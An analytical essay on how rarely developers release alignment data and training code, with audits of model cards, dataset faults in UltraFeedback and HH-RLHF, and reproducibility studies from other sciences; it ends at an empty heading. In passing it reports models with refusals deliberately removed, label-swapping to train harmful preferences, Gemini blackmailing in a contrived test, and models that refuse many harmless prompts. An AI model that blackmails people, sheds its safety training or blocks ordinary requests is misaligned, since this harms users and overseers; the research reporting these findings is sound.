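The best evidence on alignment fine-tuning is a by-product of Han and Takahashi's safety audit. Before testing any models, they had to find fine-tunes with enough documentation to be worth testing, and they published how many remained at each step.

Han and Takahashi began with four popular families of models with one to two billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They searched Hugging Face for fine-tunes and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) in these families and found 2,688 derivatives. They kept the model cards that matched keywords on fine-tuning and safety, such as "lora", "dpo" or "refusal". They then used a language model to check whether each remaining card explicitly documented the task, the training method, the training dataset, and any safety-related purpose or measure.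 They repeated the process for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

| Step | Four small families | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives found | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Cards that passed the keyword filter | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Task documented | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Method documented | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Dataset documented | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Safety purpose or measure documented | 147 | 324 | 12 |
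| All four documented | 65 | 213 | 4 |

Uploaders described how they had trained a model much more often than what they had trained it on. In the small families, 1,060 cards documented a method and 362 documented a dataset. The gap matters for causal claims because outsiders can't reproduce a result from the method alone.

Derivatives of larger models were more likely to have a documented dataset. The share of all derivatives with one was 13 percent in the small families, 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 43 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model takes more money and skill, so that group may include fewer beginners and test uploads. It also has only 132 derivatives.

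The table also allows a rough estimate of how many cards that mention safety document a dataset. Any card with all four items documents a dataset and a safety purpose or measure. In the small families, therefore, at least 65 of the 147 safety cards (44 percent) documented a dataset, compared with 28 percent of all cards that passed the filter. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least 66 percent of safety cards did, compared with 35 percent of all cards that passed. So people who write about safety on a card seem more likely than other uploaders to say what data they used.

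That would be mildly encouraging if the labels were reliable, but the judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. A judge that tends to answer "yes" to every question about a long, tidy card would produce the same pattern. Han and Takahashi reviewed the top-scoring cards by hand to choose models for the audit. That review would catch some false positives among those cards, but not the datasets that the judge missed in other cards. The keyword filter, which discarded about half of the small-model derivatives before the judging step, could also have removed cards that named a dataset but used none of the expected terms.

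"Documented" is also a weaker condition than "reachable". The judge read the card's text, and the published count doesn't show whether links worked, datasets were complete or licences allowed reuse. A judge could reasonably label a card like the ReAligned classifier's as either documented or undocumented, because it gives the number of training examples but not the dataset's name.

The safety count can also include models whose makers set out to remove safety training, because Han and Takahashi's question covered any safety-related intent. In their list of the models they went on to test, an "abliterated" Llama and another Llama labelled "Uncensored" both have a "Yes" in the safety column, with notes saying that their makers removed refusals. The list gives no training dataset for either. Two models fine-tuned on a dataset called "sft-harm-data" have a "No". The 147 cards therefore all mention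 safety, but an unknown number of them belong to models that their makers deliberately made less safe.

Even if every documented dataset in the small families were complete, reachable and correctly identified, 87 percent of the derivatives would still lack one. The share with usable data is probably well below the remaining 13 percent, because Stalnaker and colleagues failed to match many dataset references, though a better judge might find datasets that this one missed.

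A proper count for safety fine-tunes would take only about 80 hours, at ten minutes a card. The judge marked 483 cards across the three groups as documenting safety, and Han and Takahashi released its prompts and logs. A person could open each card, set aside the models built to refuse less, follow the dataset links and check the licences. An outsider still could not check some conditions, since only the developer may know whether the linked version is the one used in training, but the count would be much firmer than any available now.

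### Instruction and preference data in the openness indexes

For openness indexes, researchers score a limited number of well-known models against fixed criteria. This lets them separate alignment data from pretraining data, which the hub-wide counts don't do.

A June 2023 survey by Liesenfeld and colleagues scored 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features. Most of the projects shared source code and some of their pretraining data. At most half shared the data from the reinforcement learning step, even though that step did much to make the models follow instructions. Many of the projects also built on an existing base model whose data was undocumented, so they could not have disclosed everything.

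*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) reports that among 40 prominent language models released between 2019 and 2023, weights and the code for running the models were about as likely to be open as closed. Training data, including data for fine-tuning and alignment, was mostly closed, as were the code and data for safety evaluations. Outsiders therefore usually could not inspect the alignment data or rerun the developers' safety evaluations.

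The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of the 2023 survey, keeps this distinction. It has separate criteria for "base model data", "end user model data" (what developers used to turn a base model into the version people talk to) and training code. The edition of 27 August 2026 lists more than 120 models, from fully open projects such as OLMo and Apertus to Grok 2. The index is most useful for looking up a particular model. Its overview doesn't give the number of developers who released their end-user data, and that number wouldn't describe the hub anyway, because most of the listed models come from companies, universities and research groups.

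The index lists the base model as unspecified, unknown or undisclosed for 13 entries, including Qwen, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT OSS. Outsiders therefore have no identified base model to compare these models with when measuring the effect of the developer's own alignment training.

Stanford's index, described by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, rather than individual releases, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three bear directly on reproduction: whether a third party has direct access to the training data, whether the description of the data is detailed enough for outsiders to recreate it, and whether the company releases code for training and running the model. None of the 100 indicators covers instruction or preference data alone, so a company that published all its preference pairs but kept its pretraining text private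 might get no credit for direct data access.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The size of that drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. Training data was among the least transparent topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

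Releasing weights did not guarantee a high transparency score. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five companies with open-weight models outscored the eight others overall, but IBM (95 points) and AI21 Labs (66) accounted for the lead, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Many public fine-tunes, including most of those that Han and Takahashi counted, start from these three companies' models. Someone who fine-tunes Llama or Qwen can publish all of their own training data and still be unable to say what alignment data the parent model was trained on.

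### Training code

Figures on training code are even scarcer than figures on data. Longpre and colleagues' annotators recorded architectures, training methods and data, but not whether the developer had released the code. Hugging Face's standard metadata has fields for datasets and parent models, but the studies that rely on it have no equivalent count for training scripts. One of the few direct counts is the 2023 finding that most of 15 projects shared source code, and Liesenfeld and colleagues selected those 15 partly because the projects aimed to be open.

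Liang and colleagues' card study offers an indirect measure. Among cards with a training section, 39.5 percent (29 percent of all cards) gave settings such as the batch size or number of passes through the data, and 25.1 percent (19 percent of all cards) described the steps of the training procedure. Automatic tools produce some of this text. Most of the cards' environmental sections matched a template from Hugging Face's own training software, and such tools can fill in training settings just as easily.

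Someone can attempt a similar run from a list of settings, but the list may omit the detail that caused the result, such as the tokenizer mismatch that misled the Apertus team.

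## What has released alignment data revealed, and why do developers withhold it?

Outsiders examining public alignment data have found badly rated answers labelled as the best, a whole benchmark among the training prompts, and harmful replies marked as the harmless choice. Many developers had already trained models on these datasets. Developers have real reasons to keep alignment data private, but most of those reasons apply to only part of a dataset, or justify limiting who can see it rather than withholding all of it.

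### What the main releases contain

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models with the alignment data used to train them, and the Apertus project did the same. Outsiders can use these releases to check claims about those models. HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 are standalone datasets. Outsiders can inspect them just as closely, but can't tell from them what other data a company used to train its own models.

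| Release | What outsiders get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | Weights, with supervised and preference data | The pretraining data of its parent, Llama 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs and the data for every stage | The training data of any outside model that wrote synthetic answers |
| Apertus 1.5 | Weights, the final data mixture, fixed preference pairs and the charter | The pairs generated during online DPO, which has no fixed dataset |
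| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Pairs of replies, with the one that crowdworkers preferred | A definition of harm, severity labels and the weights of Anthropic's models |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Two answers per prompt, each labelled safe or unsafe, and a choice between them | A safe answer to many of the prompts |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia) | Rated answers, under a licence that allows commercial reuse | Safety ratings |

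Nvidia has also released a separate content-safety dataset, which the Aegis model discussed earlier used.

Tülu 3 greatly increased the amount of public preference data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, complains in his Interconnects newsletter post *Tülu 3* that open developers had relied mostly on a single dataset, UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 samples. Tülu 3 used more than 300,000 prompts. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released separate supervised, preference and reinforcement learning data for the models that reason before answering and for those that answer directly. Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, adds no comparable data because the five small models in *Introducing Olmicro* are base models.

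Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that most "open" models come with only their weights and sometimes a technical report. Alibaba also withheld the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

### Wrong scores and test questions in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 scored and critiqued every answer. Many developers use a "binarized" version, which keeps only two answers per prompt. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the highest-scored answer becomes the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three becomes the rejected one. Hugging Face's H4 team trained the chat model Zephyr-7B-β on this version, which has 61,100 training pairs.

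Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the scoring fault by sorting the preferred answers by score and reading those at the top, some of which were plainly bad. When Argilla's staff added GPT-4's critiques to the display, they saw very negative comments next to the maximum score of 10. They found hundreds of such cases, reported the fault to UltraFeedback's maintainers and told the H4 team. They later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

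The binarized version made this fault worse. Since no answer can outscore a 10, a bad answer with that score would usually become the preferred one. If each of the 2,000 examples was a single answer, they made up only 0.8 percent of the roughly 256,000 answers in UltraFeedback, but up to 3 percent of the prompts could have taught a model to imitate an answer that GPT-4 had criticised harshly. While work on the original dataset continued, Argilla built new pairs from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and trained its own model, Notus, on them. Argilla could do this because UltraFeedback's creators had published the critiques and separate ratings. If they had released only the preferred and rejected answers, the fault would have been much harder to find.

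The second fault is that UltraFeedback includes every question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024) used this part of the dataset, which has 817 questions and 3,268 answers. The questions make up about 1.3 percent of UltraFeedback's prompts. A developer who trained a model on all of UltraFeedback and then reported a TruthfulQA score was testing the model on questions from its training data.

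*UltraFeedback* (2023) had warned users about this kind of overlap. It reports searching for 13-word sequences shared with three test sets and removing 48 samples. It did not check other benchmarks thoroughly, and advised researchers to remove any overlap with their own tests before using the data.

Lambert, posting as natolambert, raised the problem with the maintainers of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He named Zephyr-7B-β and a model that Ai2 was still building, and said the overlap probably raised their scores unrealistically. The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. The discussion records no correction to Zephyr's score. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, posted on another model's page, the user YodelJudo asked whether that model had the same problem and pointed to cleaned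 versions of the dataset from Ai2 and Argilla, which do not fix models already trained on the old one.

The overlap was much smaller by the time of Tülu 3. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 against 17 benchmarks and found 0.61 percent contamination for TruthfulQA, which would be 5 of its 817 questions if the percentage refers to test questions. The highest figure was 2.72 percent, for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

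Overlap between training data and a test doesn't always raise scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that a public preference dataset contained prompts from RewardBench, a test for reward models. Skywork's developers removed the affected pairs and retrained their models with the same settings. Overall performance did not drop, and the scores for safety and reasoning rose. Because Zephyr's data is public, anyone with enough computing power could run the same experiment on it to find out how much of its TruthfulQA score came from the overlap.

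UltraFeedback's preferences may also be a poor guide to safety. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs with three independent scorers. The two general-purpose scorers agreed with the dataset's preferred answer 73.0 and 74.6 percent of the time, but the one trained on safety data agreed only 45.2 percent of the time. The paper interprets this as evidence that the labels favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. But a safety scorer may have little basis for choosing between two harmless answers, so agreement near 50 percent could also mean that many of the pairs have nothing to do with safety. Either way, a developer who trains only on UltraFeedback has little evidence that its preferences taught the model to be safe.

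### Harmful answers labelled as harmless

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset is a better test case for safety claims, because Anthropic designed part of it to make models less harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that developers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two answers, which made the other answer the preferred one. Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm so that it would get varied examples.

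Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 preferred replies in the harmless part. Only 11.8 percent were what they had expected, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, but crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The exact shares are uncertain because only one person labelled each conversation.

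To find out what models learn from this data, they took three older models without extensive safety training and trained one version of each on the helpful part alone and another on the full dataset. They then tested both versions on safe and unsafe prompts.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused: helpful part only | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: helpful part only | Safe prompts refused: full data |
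|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.08% | 61.24% | 0.10% | 33.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40% | 44.24% | 0.08% | 16.00% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98% | 62.54% | 0.13% | 25.95% |

Models trained on the data learned to refuse harmful requests, even with so few good refusals among the preferred replies. They also learned to refuse many harmless ones. The GPT-2 model refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20 percent of those with the word "older". Some of the apparent refusals may have been confusion, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models often apologised for not understanding the question. A model card that reported only the refusal rate on unsafe prompts would not have shown either problem.

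Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a similar fault in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o-mini, which they used as a judge, rated 82.2 percent of the preferred answers unsafe, though "preferred" in this dataset means only the safer of the two. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected answers were safe. Many of these may have been rejected for being less useful, since about 73 percent of HH-RLHF as a whole consists of helpfulness comparisons.

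Both percentages depend on a single AI judge, but users of PKU-SafeRLHF can partly correct the problem without an AI judge. The dataset labels each answer safe or unsafe, so users can keep only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, as *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) did. Kumar and colleagues published a cleaned combination of the two datasets. They trained every method in their comparison on the cleaned data, so their results don't show how much the cleaning improved safety.

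### Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

With a fully open model, outsiders can also test which examples caused a fault. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that preference training on the Tülu 3 data and on Dolci, the Olmo 3 data, improved general performance but made models less robust to some harmful requests. In a related experiment on OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to flag the preference pairs behind one such change. Retraining without those pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78 percent.

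Goodfire takes the second result as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. The labels may instead have correctly recorded which answer was more helpful, and swapping them may just have added safety training. Either way, the removal experiment is strong evidence that the flagged pairs caused much of the behaviour.

Access to the training data doesn't guarantee that unwanted behaviour will be easy to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data didn't eliminate the behaviour, but having a different teacher model write the answers did. A developer who publishes training answers should therefore also identify the model that wrote them.

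Private training data makes it harder for outsiders to explain why a replication gives weaker results. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could make a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction, but it did not release the scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on two other models. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough, or that the newer models had less room to improve. With OpenAI's data, they could have tested the first explanation directly.

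### Competition

Barbero and colleagues, most of whom did their work at Google DeepMind, write that developers usually consider alignment data "a significant competitive asset". A company that spends heavily on good preference pairs has a reason not to give them to its rivals.

In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) draw on their own experience to list company secrecy among three common reasons why machine-learning researchers don't release code or data. They reply that secrecy gains the company only a little time if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the work, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't.

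This reply works less well for alignment data than for code. A paper can explain DPO completely and still leave out the 200,000 preference pairs that produced the result, and collecting equivalent pairs might take a rival many months. Secrecy can therefore protect a real advantage. It protects less once the weights are public, because others may be able to extract the data from the model. Barbero and colleagues, for example, recovered close copies of training examples from OLMo 2.

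Competition is a good reason to restrict access to the data, for example by letting an outside auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement. It is also a good reason to give no access if a company claims only that its model behaves in a certain way, since anyone with the weights can test that. But if the company also claims that its dataset caused the behaviour, readers have no reason to accept that claim without some independent check.

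### Licences and the terms of teacher models

Developers often build alignment data from other people's datasets, and some licences forbid redistribution. A developer can still publish the name and version of each source, the rows it used and the edits it made, so that anyone with lawful access to the sources could rebuild the training set. The developer can also release the data it wrote itself, which may matter most for a safety claim.

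Terms of use are a related obstacle, because providers of teacher models such as GPT-4 restrict the commercial use of data generated with them. Nvidia released HelpSteer2 under a permissive licence partly to give developers an alternative. But restricting commercial use does not prohibit publication, and UltraFeedback has been public since 2023 even though GPT-4 scored all of it.

These reasons can justify restricting or withholding the affected text, but not hiding where it came from. A developer may be reluctant to name the teacher model because doing so would reveal a breach of that model's terms. That motive is understandable, but it doesn't give others a good reason to trust the claim.

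### Privacy and harmful content

Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical details, names and confessions. Removing the names may not protect users' privacy, since people often describe themselves in ways that friends or colleagues would recognise. Annotators also have a claim to privacy, especially if their employer or government might object to the answers they preferred.

Some developers avoid the problem by using conversations that are already public. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's supervised data, or about 14 percent, come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A company with private logs could ask users for permission to release them, or let an auditor search them on the company's computers. It could also replace annotators' names with random codes, so that outsiders can still see whether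 a few people made most of the choices.

Privacy is a good reason not to release conversations that users never agreed to share, but it doesn't apply to synthetic prompts, grading instructions or answers that a model wrote without using anyone's personal information.

Harmful content is harder to avoid, because safety training often needs examples of bad answers. Preference data adds to the risk because someone can swap the preferred and rejected answers to train a model to favour harmful ones. But the released datasets HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF already contain many harmful replies, so withholding more insults or shoplifting tips would do very little to prevent harm.

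Access should depend on what the text would help someone do. Most of the harmful material can be restricted to vetted researchers, but answers that give workable instructions for a weapon should be withheld even from them. The developer can still publish the refusals, the number of examples in each category and a description of how it chose them. Outsiders could then at least check for supposed refusals that don't actually refuse, which were the main problem in HH-RLHF.

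### Preparation costs and departed staff

Hicsonmez and colleagues reject the excuse that researchers had no time to tidy their work before release, arguing that if the software is messy, the results may be unreliable too. Alignment data files should be easy to publish, since the developer must have had them to train the model. Checking licences and removing personal details can take much longer. That work justifies delaying the release or publishing the data in parts, but it doesn't explain why developers leave the names of the datasets out of a model card.

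Even when developers release the data, using it can be expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained their 32-billion-parameter model in about nine days with a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $440,000 if the whole cluster ran throughout, which few outsiders could afford.

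They can still learn a lot without doing so. Argilla found the UltraFeedback fault by sorting and reading examples, and Chehbouni and colleagues labelled theirs by hand. Smaller training experiments are also affordable. Kumar and colleagues ran all of theirs on a single GPU, using models with eight or nine billion parameters.

The last reason is that the person who prepared the data has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't accept this either, because preparing work for release should be part of the job, even for an intern who stays only a few months. A departure can make old data hard to reconstruct if nobody recorded which files went into which run, but that is a reason to withdraw or weaken the causal claim.

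Releasing the data together with the model avoids the problem. Lambert, who had worked on post-training for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, announced his departure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. Outsiders can examine those models' data without his help because Ai2 had already published it.

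## How often do scientists in other fields keep promises to share data?

Scientists who offer their data "on request" usually don't send it. When researchers took up that offer for 1,792 biomedical manuscripts, they received data for about 7 percent. Authors who say their data is already public are right more often, although the share of missing datasets ranges from about one in six to four in five. Even when the material is available, other researchers often can't reproduce the published numbers from it. But studies in psychology give little reason to treat withheld data as a sign of error.

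### Data available on request

Many journals require a data availability statement, which says whether and how readers can obtain an article's data. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined every article that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. Of the 3,556 articles, 3,416 had a statement. The most common type, at 42 percent, offered the data on reasonable request.

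Gabelica and colleagues then requested data from 1,792 manuscripts whose statements expressed willingness to share. Only 254 authors replied, and almost half of them (123) supplied data. The requests may have been easy to ignore because they were part of a survey and asked authors to consent to take part. Someone with a particular use for one dataset might do better.

Hussey (2025), in *Data is not available upon request*, tried much harder to get data from a smaller group of authors. The sample was 52 articles from 2018 to 2022 that used the same psychological test, the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure. Hussey wrote to at least two co-authors of each article and allowed 60 days for an answer. If authors objected to making their data public, Hussey offered to keep it private and sign an agreement. Hussey received replies about 43 articles. Authors said they could share data for 22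 articles and shared it for 14.

Over those five years, the share of articles with a data availability statement rose from 0 to 100 percent, but actual sharing did not increase similarly. Hussey obtained data for 3 of the 18 articles that promised to share on request (17 percent) and for 8 of the 31 with no statement (26 percent). If two more of the 18 had shared, their rate would have been the higher one, so the study doesn't show that a promise makes sharing less likely. Gabelica and colleagues also concluded that authors who promise data share it about as often as authors who say nothing.

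Hussey's sample is small and specialised. Hussey had also published criticism of research that used this test, which may have made some authors less willing to share their data, but knew many of them personally, which may have made others more willing.

Results from other studies are less consistent. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed medical and health research and found that success rates for data requests ranged from 0 to 37 percent. The range was 0 to 100 percent when authors had promised data on request and 0 to 30 percent when they had made no statement. Promises may therefore be more reliable in some fields or journals than in others, but several of the studies made few requests (one made only one), so the extremes aren't very informative.

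The problem is much older than data availability statements. According to Hussey, Wolins obtained data for 24 percent of 37 psychology articles in 1962. Wicherts and colleagues obtained data for about a quarter of articles in 2006, and Tedersoo and colleagues for 40 percent of 57 psychology articles in 2021.

Many of the failures to share data had ordinary causes. Some authors Hussey tried to reach had retired or left academia, and one had recently wiped the laptop that held the data for several studies. Sixteen authors referred Hussey to a colleague, almost always without working contact details. One data-sharing statement named a contact person who had never had the data.

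Other explanations were less convincing. Four authors cited ethical objections even though their own articles had offered the data. When Hussey proposed a private agreement, three of the four either said the data was lost or stopped replying. In three other cases, negotiations with a university's data manager were still ongoing after eight months, and the proposed terms included signatures from both universities' presidents.

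The wording of the promise also leaves authors room to refuse. Researchers describe disputes on the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) website over what counts as a "reasonable request" and who may decide. In one case, they doubted an article's statistics and wanted the data to check them. An author can easily regard such a request as unreasonable, although checking results is one of the main reasons for sharing data.

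### Data declared public

A statement that data is already public is easier to test because a reader can follow the link. In a 2023 review, Hamilton and colleagues combined 105 studies covering 2.1 million articles. They estimated that 8 percent of medical articles from 2016 to 2021 included a statement that their data was public, while 2 percent actually had public data. The share with such a statement rose from 4 percent in 2014 to 9 percent in 2020, but actual sharing did not clearly increase. Fewer than 0.5 percent of articles included a statement that their code was public.

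Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* reports a similar gap in 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020. Nine percent pledged to make all their data public, and 3 percent did so.

The 8 and 2 percent estimates come from overlapping but not identical sets of studies, so they don't establish that authors broke most of their promises, though they seem to imply it. Individual studies found very different failure rates. Anderson and colleagues (2021), whose study is part of the review, recorded 30 data-sharing declarations among 150 articles and found the data for six. Nuijten and colleagues found a lower failure rate for PLOS journals in 2017, where 29 percent of the articles that promised data didn't have it, as Nuijten recalls in *Promised Data Unavailable?* (2026).

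The failure rate was lower still in Hamilton, Page and colleagues' *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* (2022), which examined a random sample of 306 cancer articles from 2019. Fifty-nine declared that some or all of their data was public, and 49 of those had put it somewhere accessible. But only one dataset passed the researchers' shortened version of the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which required a unique and permanent identifier, a place in a recognised repository, clear terms of access, a non-proprietary file format and a licence.

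The other 48 datasets could still be useful. Of the 59 articles, 29 failed on file format, but a proprietary spreadsheet still contains the numbers needed to rerun an analysis. The lack of a unique and permanent identifier, which affected 38 articles, is more serious because readers can't be sure which version they have. Even the dataset that passed might not reproduce the published results, since the criteria don't cover whether the data is complete or whether the file matches the analysis.

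Where authors put their data affects how well it meets the FAIR principles. *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles* scored data from 6,180 articles with working links to general-purpose repositories. Harvard Dataverse, which builds the principles into its metadata, had the highest average score, 15.8. GitHub, which leaves much more to the uploader, had the lowest, 4.5.

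Journal policy also seems to matter. The 2023 review gives these estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Journal's policy on data sharing | Articles declaring public data | Articles with public data |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 65% (36–88) | 33% (5–69) |
| Encouraged | 17% (0–62) | 8% (0–48) |
| No policy | 17% (0–59) | 4% (0–95) |

The intervals are wide because each estimate combines only two to six studies. The interval around the 4 percent figure includes almost any rate. Authors who already intend to share may also choose stricter journals, so before-and-after studies of the same journals are better evidence of a mandate's effect.

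Many authors don't share their data even when journals require it. Compliance ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the journals in the review, with a median of 40 percent. In the cancer study, Hamilton and colleagues found data for 14 of the 29 articles whose journals required all authors to share it. Authors complied much more often with requirements to include a data availability statement, which appeared in 45 of the 51 articles that needed one.

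Sharing also varied widely by type of data. In the 2023 review, Hamilton and colleagues estimated that 57 percent of articles with genetic or other sequence data actually shared it, compared with 1 percent of those with clinical trial data. Researchers who studied people were 56 percent less likely to share than those who didn't. Privacy explains some of this, but probably not all. The review cites a study by Anagnostou and colleagues of researchers working with the same kinds of human genetic data, which found that 90 percent of forensic geneticists shared it, compared with 64 percent of medical geneticists.

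### A specific, dated promise

Nuijten, a psychologist in a metaresearch group at Tilburg University, describes a promise to share data that was no easier to enforce than a vague offer, even though it named a place and a date. In 2023, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a clinical trial, the first to suggest that mindfulness-based cognitive therapy might work better than cognitive behavioural therapy in the short term. The authors promised in the data availability statement to upload a password-protected version of the data to a named university's repository when the journal accepted the article. Access would open 12 months after publication, "for any purpose".

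Nuijten's group wanted to verify the results for a doctoral thesis on mindfulness treatments. They asked for the data in 2025, after the 12 months were over. They emailed the authors repeatedly for nine months and got no reply.

After almost six months, they told the journal. It replied that it encourages data sharing but doesn't require it, and that "there is nothing the journal can do to mandate approval of your request." The journal didn't address Nuijten's complaint that it had published an article containing a promise the authors hadn't kept. It could have corrected the statement to say that the data was unavailable, or published an expression of concern, without forcing anyone to share data.

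Nuijten reports no action by the university whose repository the statement named. The trial's funder, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), has a policy that lets people raise a failure to share "in exceptional circumstances". Nuijten doubts the case qualifies because such failures are so common.

Danchev and colleagues (2021) provide a rough figure for clinical trials. Of 89 articles that said patient data would go into a repository, 17 had their data deposited. For most of the rest, the authors were waiting for an embargo to end or for regulatory approval, so some may have kept their promise later.

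### Rerunning the published analyses

Even when authors share their material, it may not reproduce their results. *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research* (Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg, 2026) tested articles based on the European Social Survey, which interviews people in about 25 countries every two years. The survey's data is public, so authors only had to share the code behind their published results and could not cite privacy or the burden of releasing a dataset as a reason to refuse.

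Krähmer and colleagues asked 1,206 authors for their code and later excluded 83 articles, mostly because they hadn't really used the survey. They obtained code for 396 of the remaining 1,123 articles (35 percent), including 11 whose authors had put it online but never replied. Another 439 authors did not reply, and 92 were unreachable. Among those who replied but didn't share, 62 had lost their code and 29 had never kept a permanent copy.

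They then randomly chose 100 of the articles with code and tried to rerun it, concentrating on 699 results that supported claims in the abstracts. They fixed small problems such as file paths and missing software packages, but not serious errors. The code reproduced 355 results exactly (51 percent), gave different numbers for 182 (26 percent), and produced no result for the other 162 (23 percent).

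The most common single cause of failure, affecting 42 results, was that the authors hadn't included their cleaned data. For another 32, the code didn't contain the relevant statistical model, probably because the authors had sent an early draft. Some articles that did reproduce started from cleaned data, so nobody could check how the authors had selected people or recoded their answers.

Most of the differences were harmless. Of the 182 results that differed, 83 were within 10 percent of the original, and only eight changed sign. The published effects weren't systematically larger than the reproduced ones, which suggests carelessness more than an effort to exaggerate. But the code also exposed errors not mentioned in the articles. For instance, one study of voting had included people under 16, who can't vote in any European country.

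If articles without code count as failures, about 18 percent of results were exactly reproducible. That is a fair estimate of the share an outsider could confirm, but it probably understates the share that were accurately reported, since some of the lost code might have worked.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked at a wider range of research for SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They sampled 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and obtained the authors' data for 146 (24 percent). For another 37, they could try to rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as a public survey.

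They assessed 145 papers. About 53 percent were precisely reproducible, and 72 percent were at least approximately so, meaning that effects were within 15 percent of the published values and p-values within 0.05. Success depended heavily on what the authors had provided:

| Material available | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
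| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 11% | 38% |

The last row is closest to knowing which public dataset a developer started from but not how the developer edited it. The sources were real and accessible, but the analysts could rarely get the exact result without the authors' own version of the data.

The rates with code are higher than in the European Social Survey audit partly because the SCORE analysts had more freedom. They could adapt code that didn't work, and if several teams tested the same claim, Miske and colleagues kept the closest result. The analysts also tested only one claim in most papers. By the stricter standard of exactly reproducing every main result, 45 of the 100 articles in the survey audit passed.

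Miske and colleagues were much more likely to get a paper's data if the journal required sharing. They obtained data for 16 percent of papers in journals with no requirements on data, code or reproducibility checks, and for between 66 and 100 percent in journals that required data sharing, with or without further conditions. Most of the stricter journals were in economics and political science, so some of the gap may come from habits in those fields.

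### Withheld data and errors

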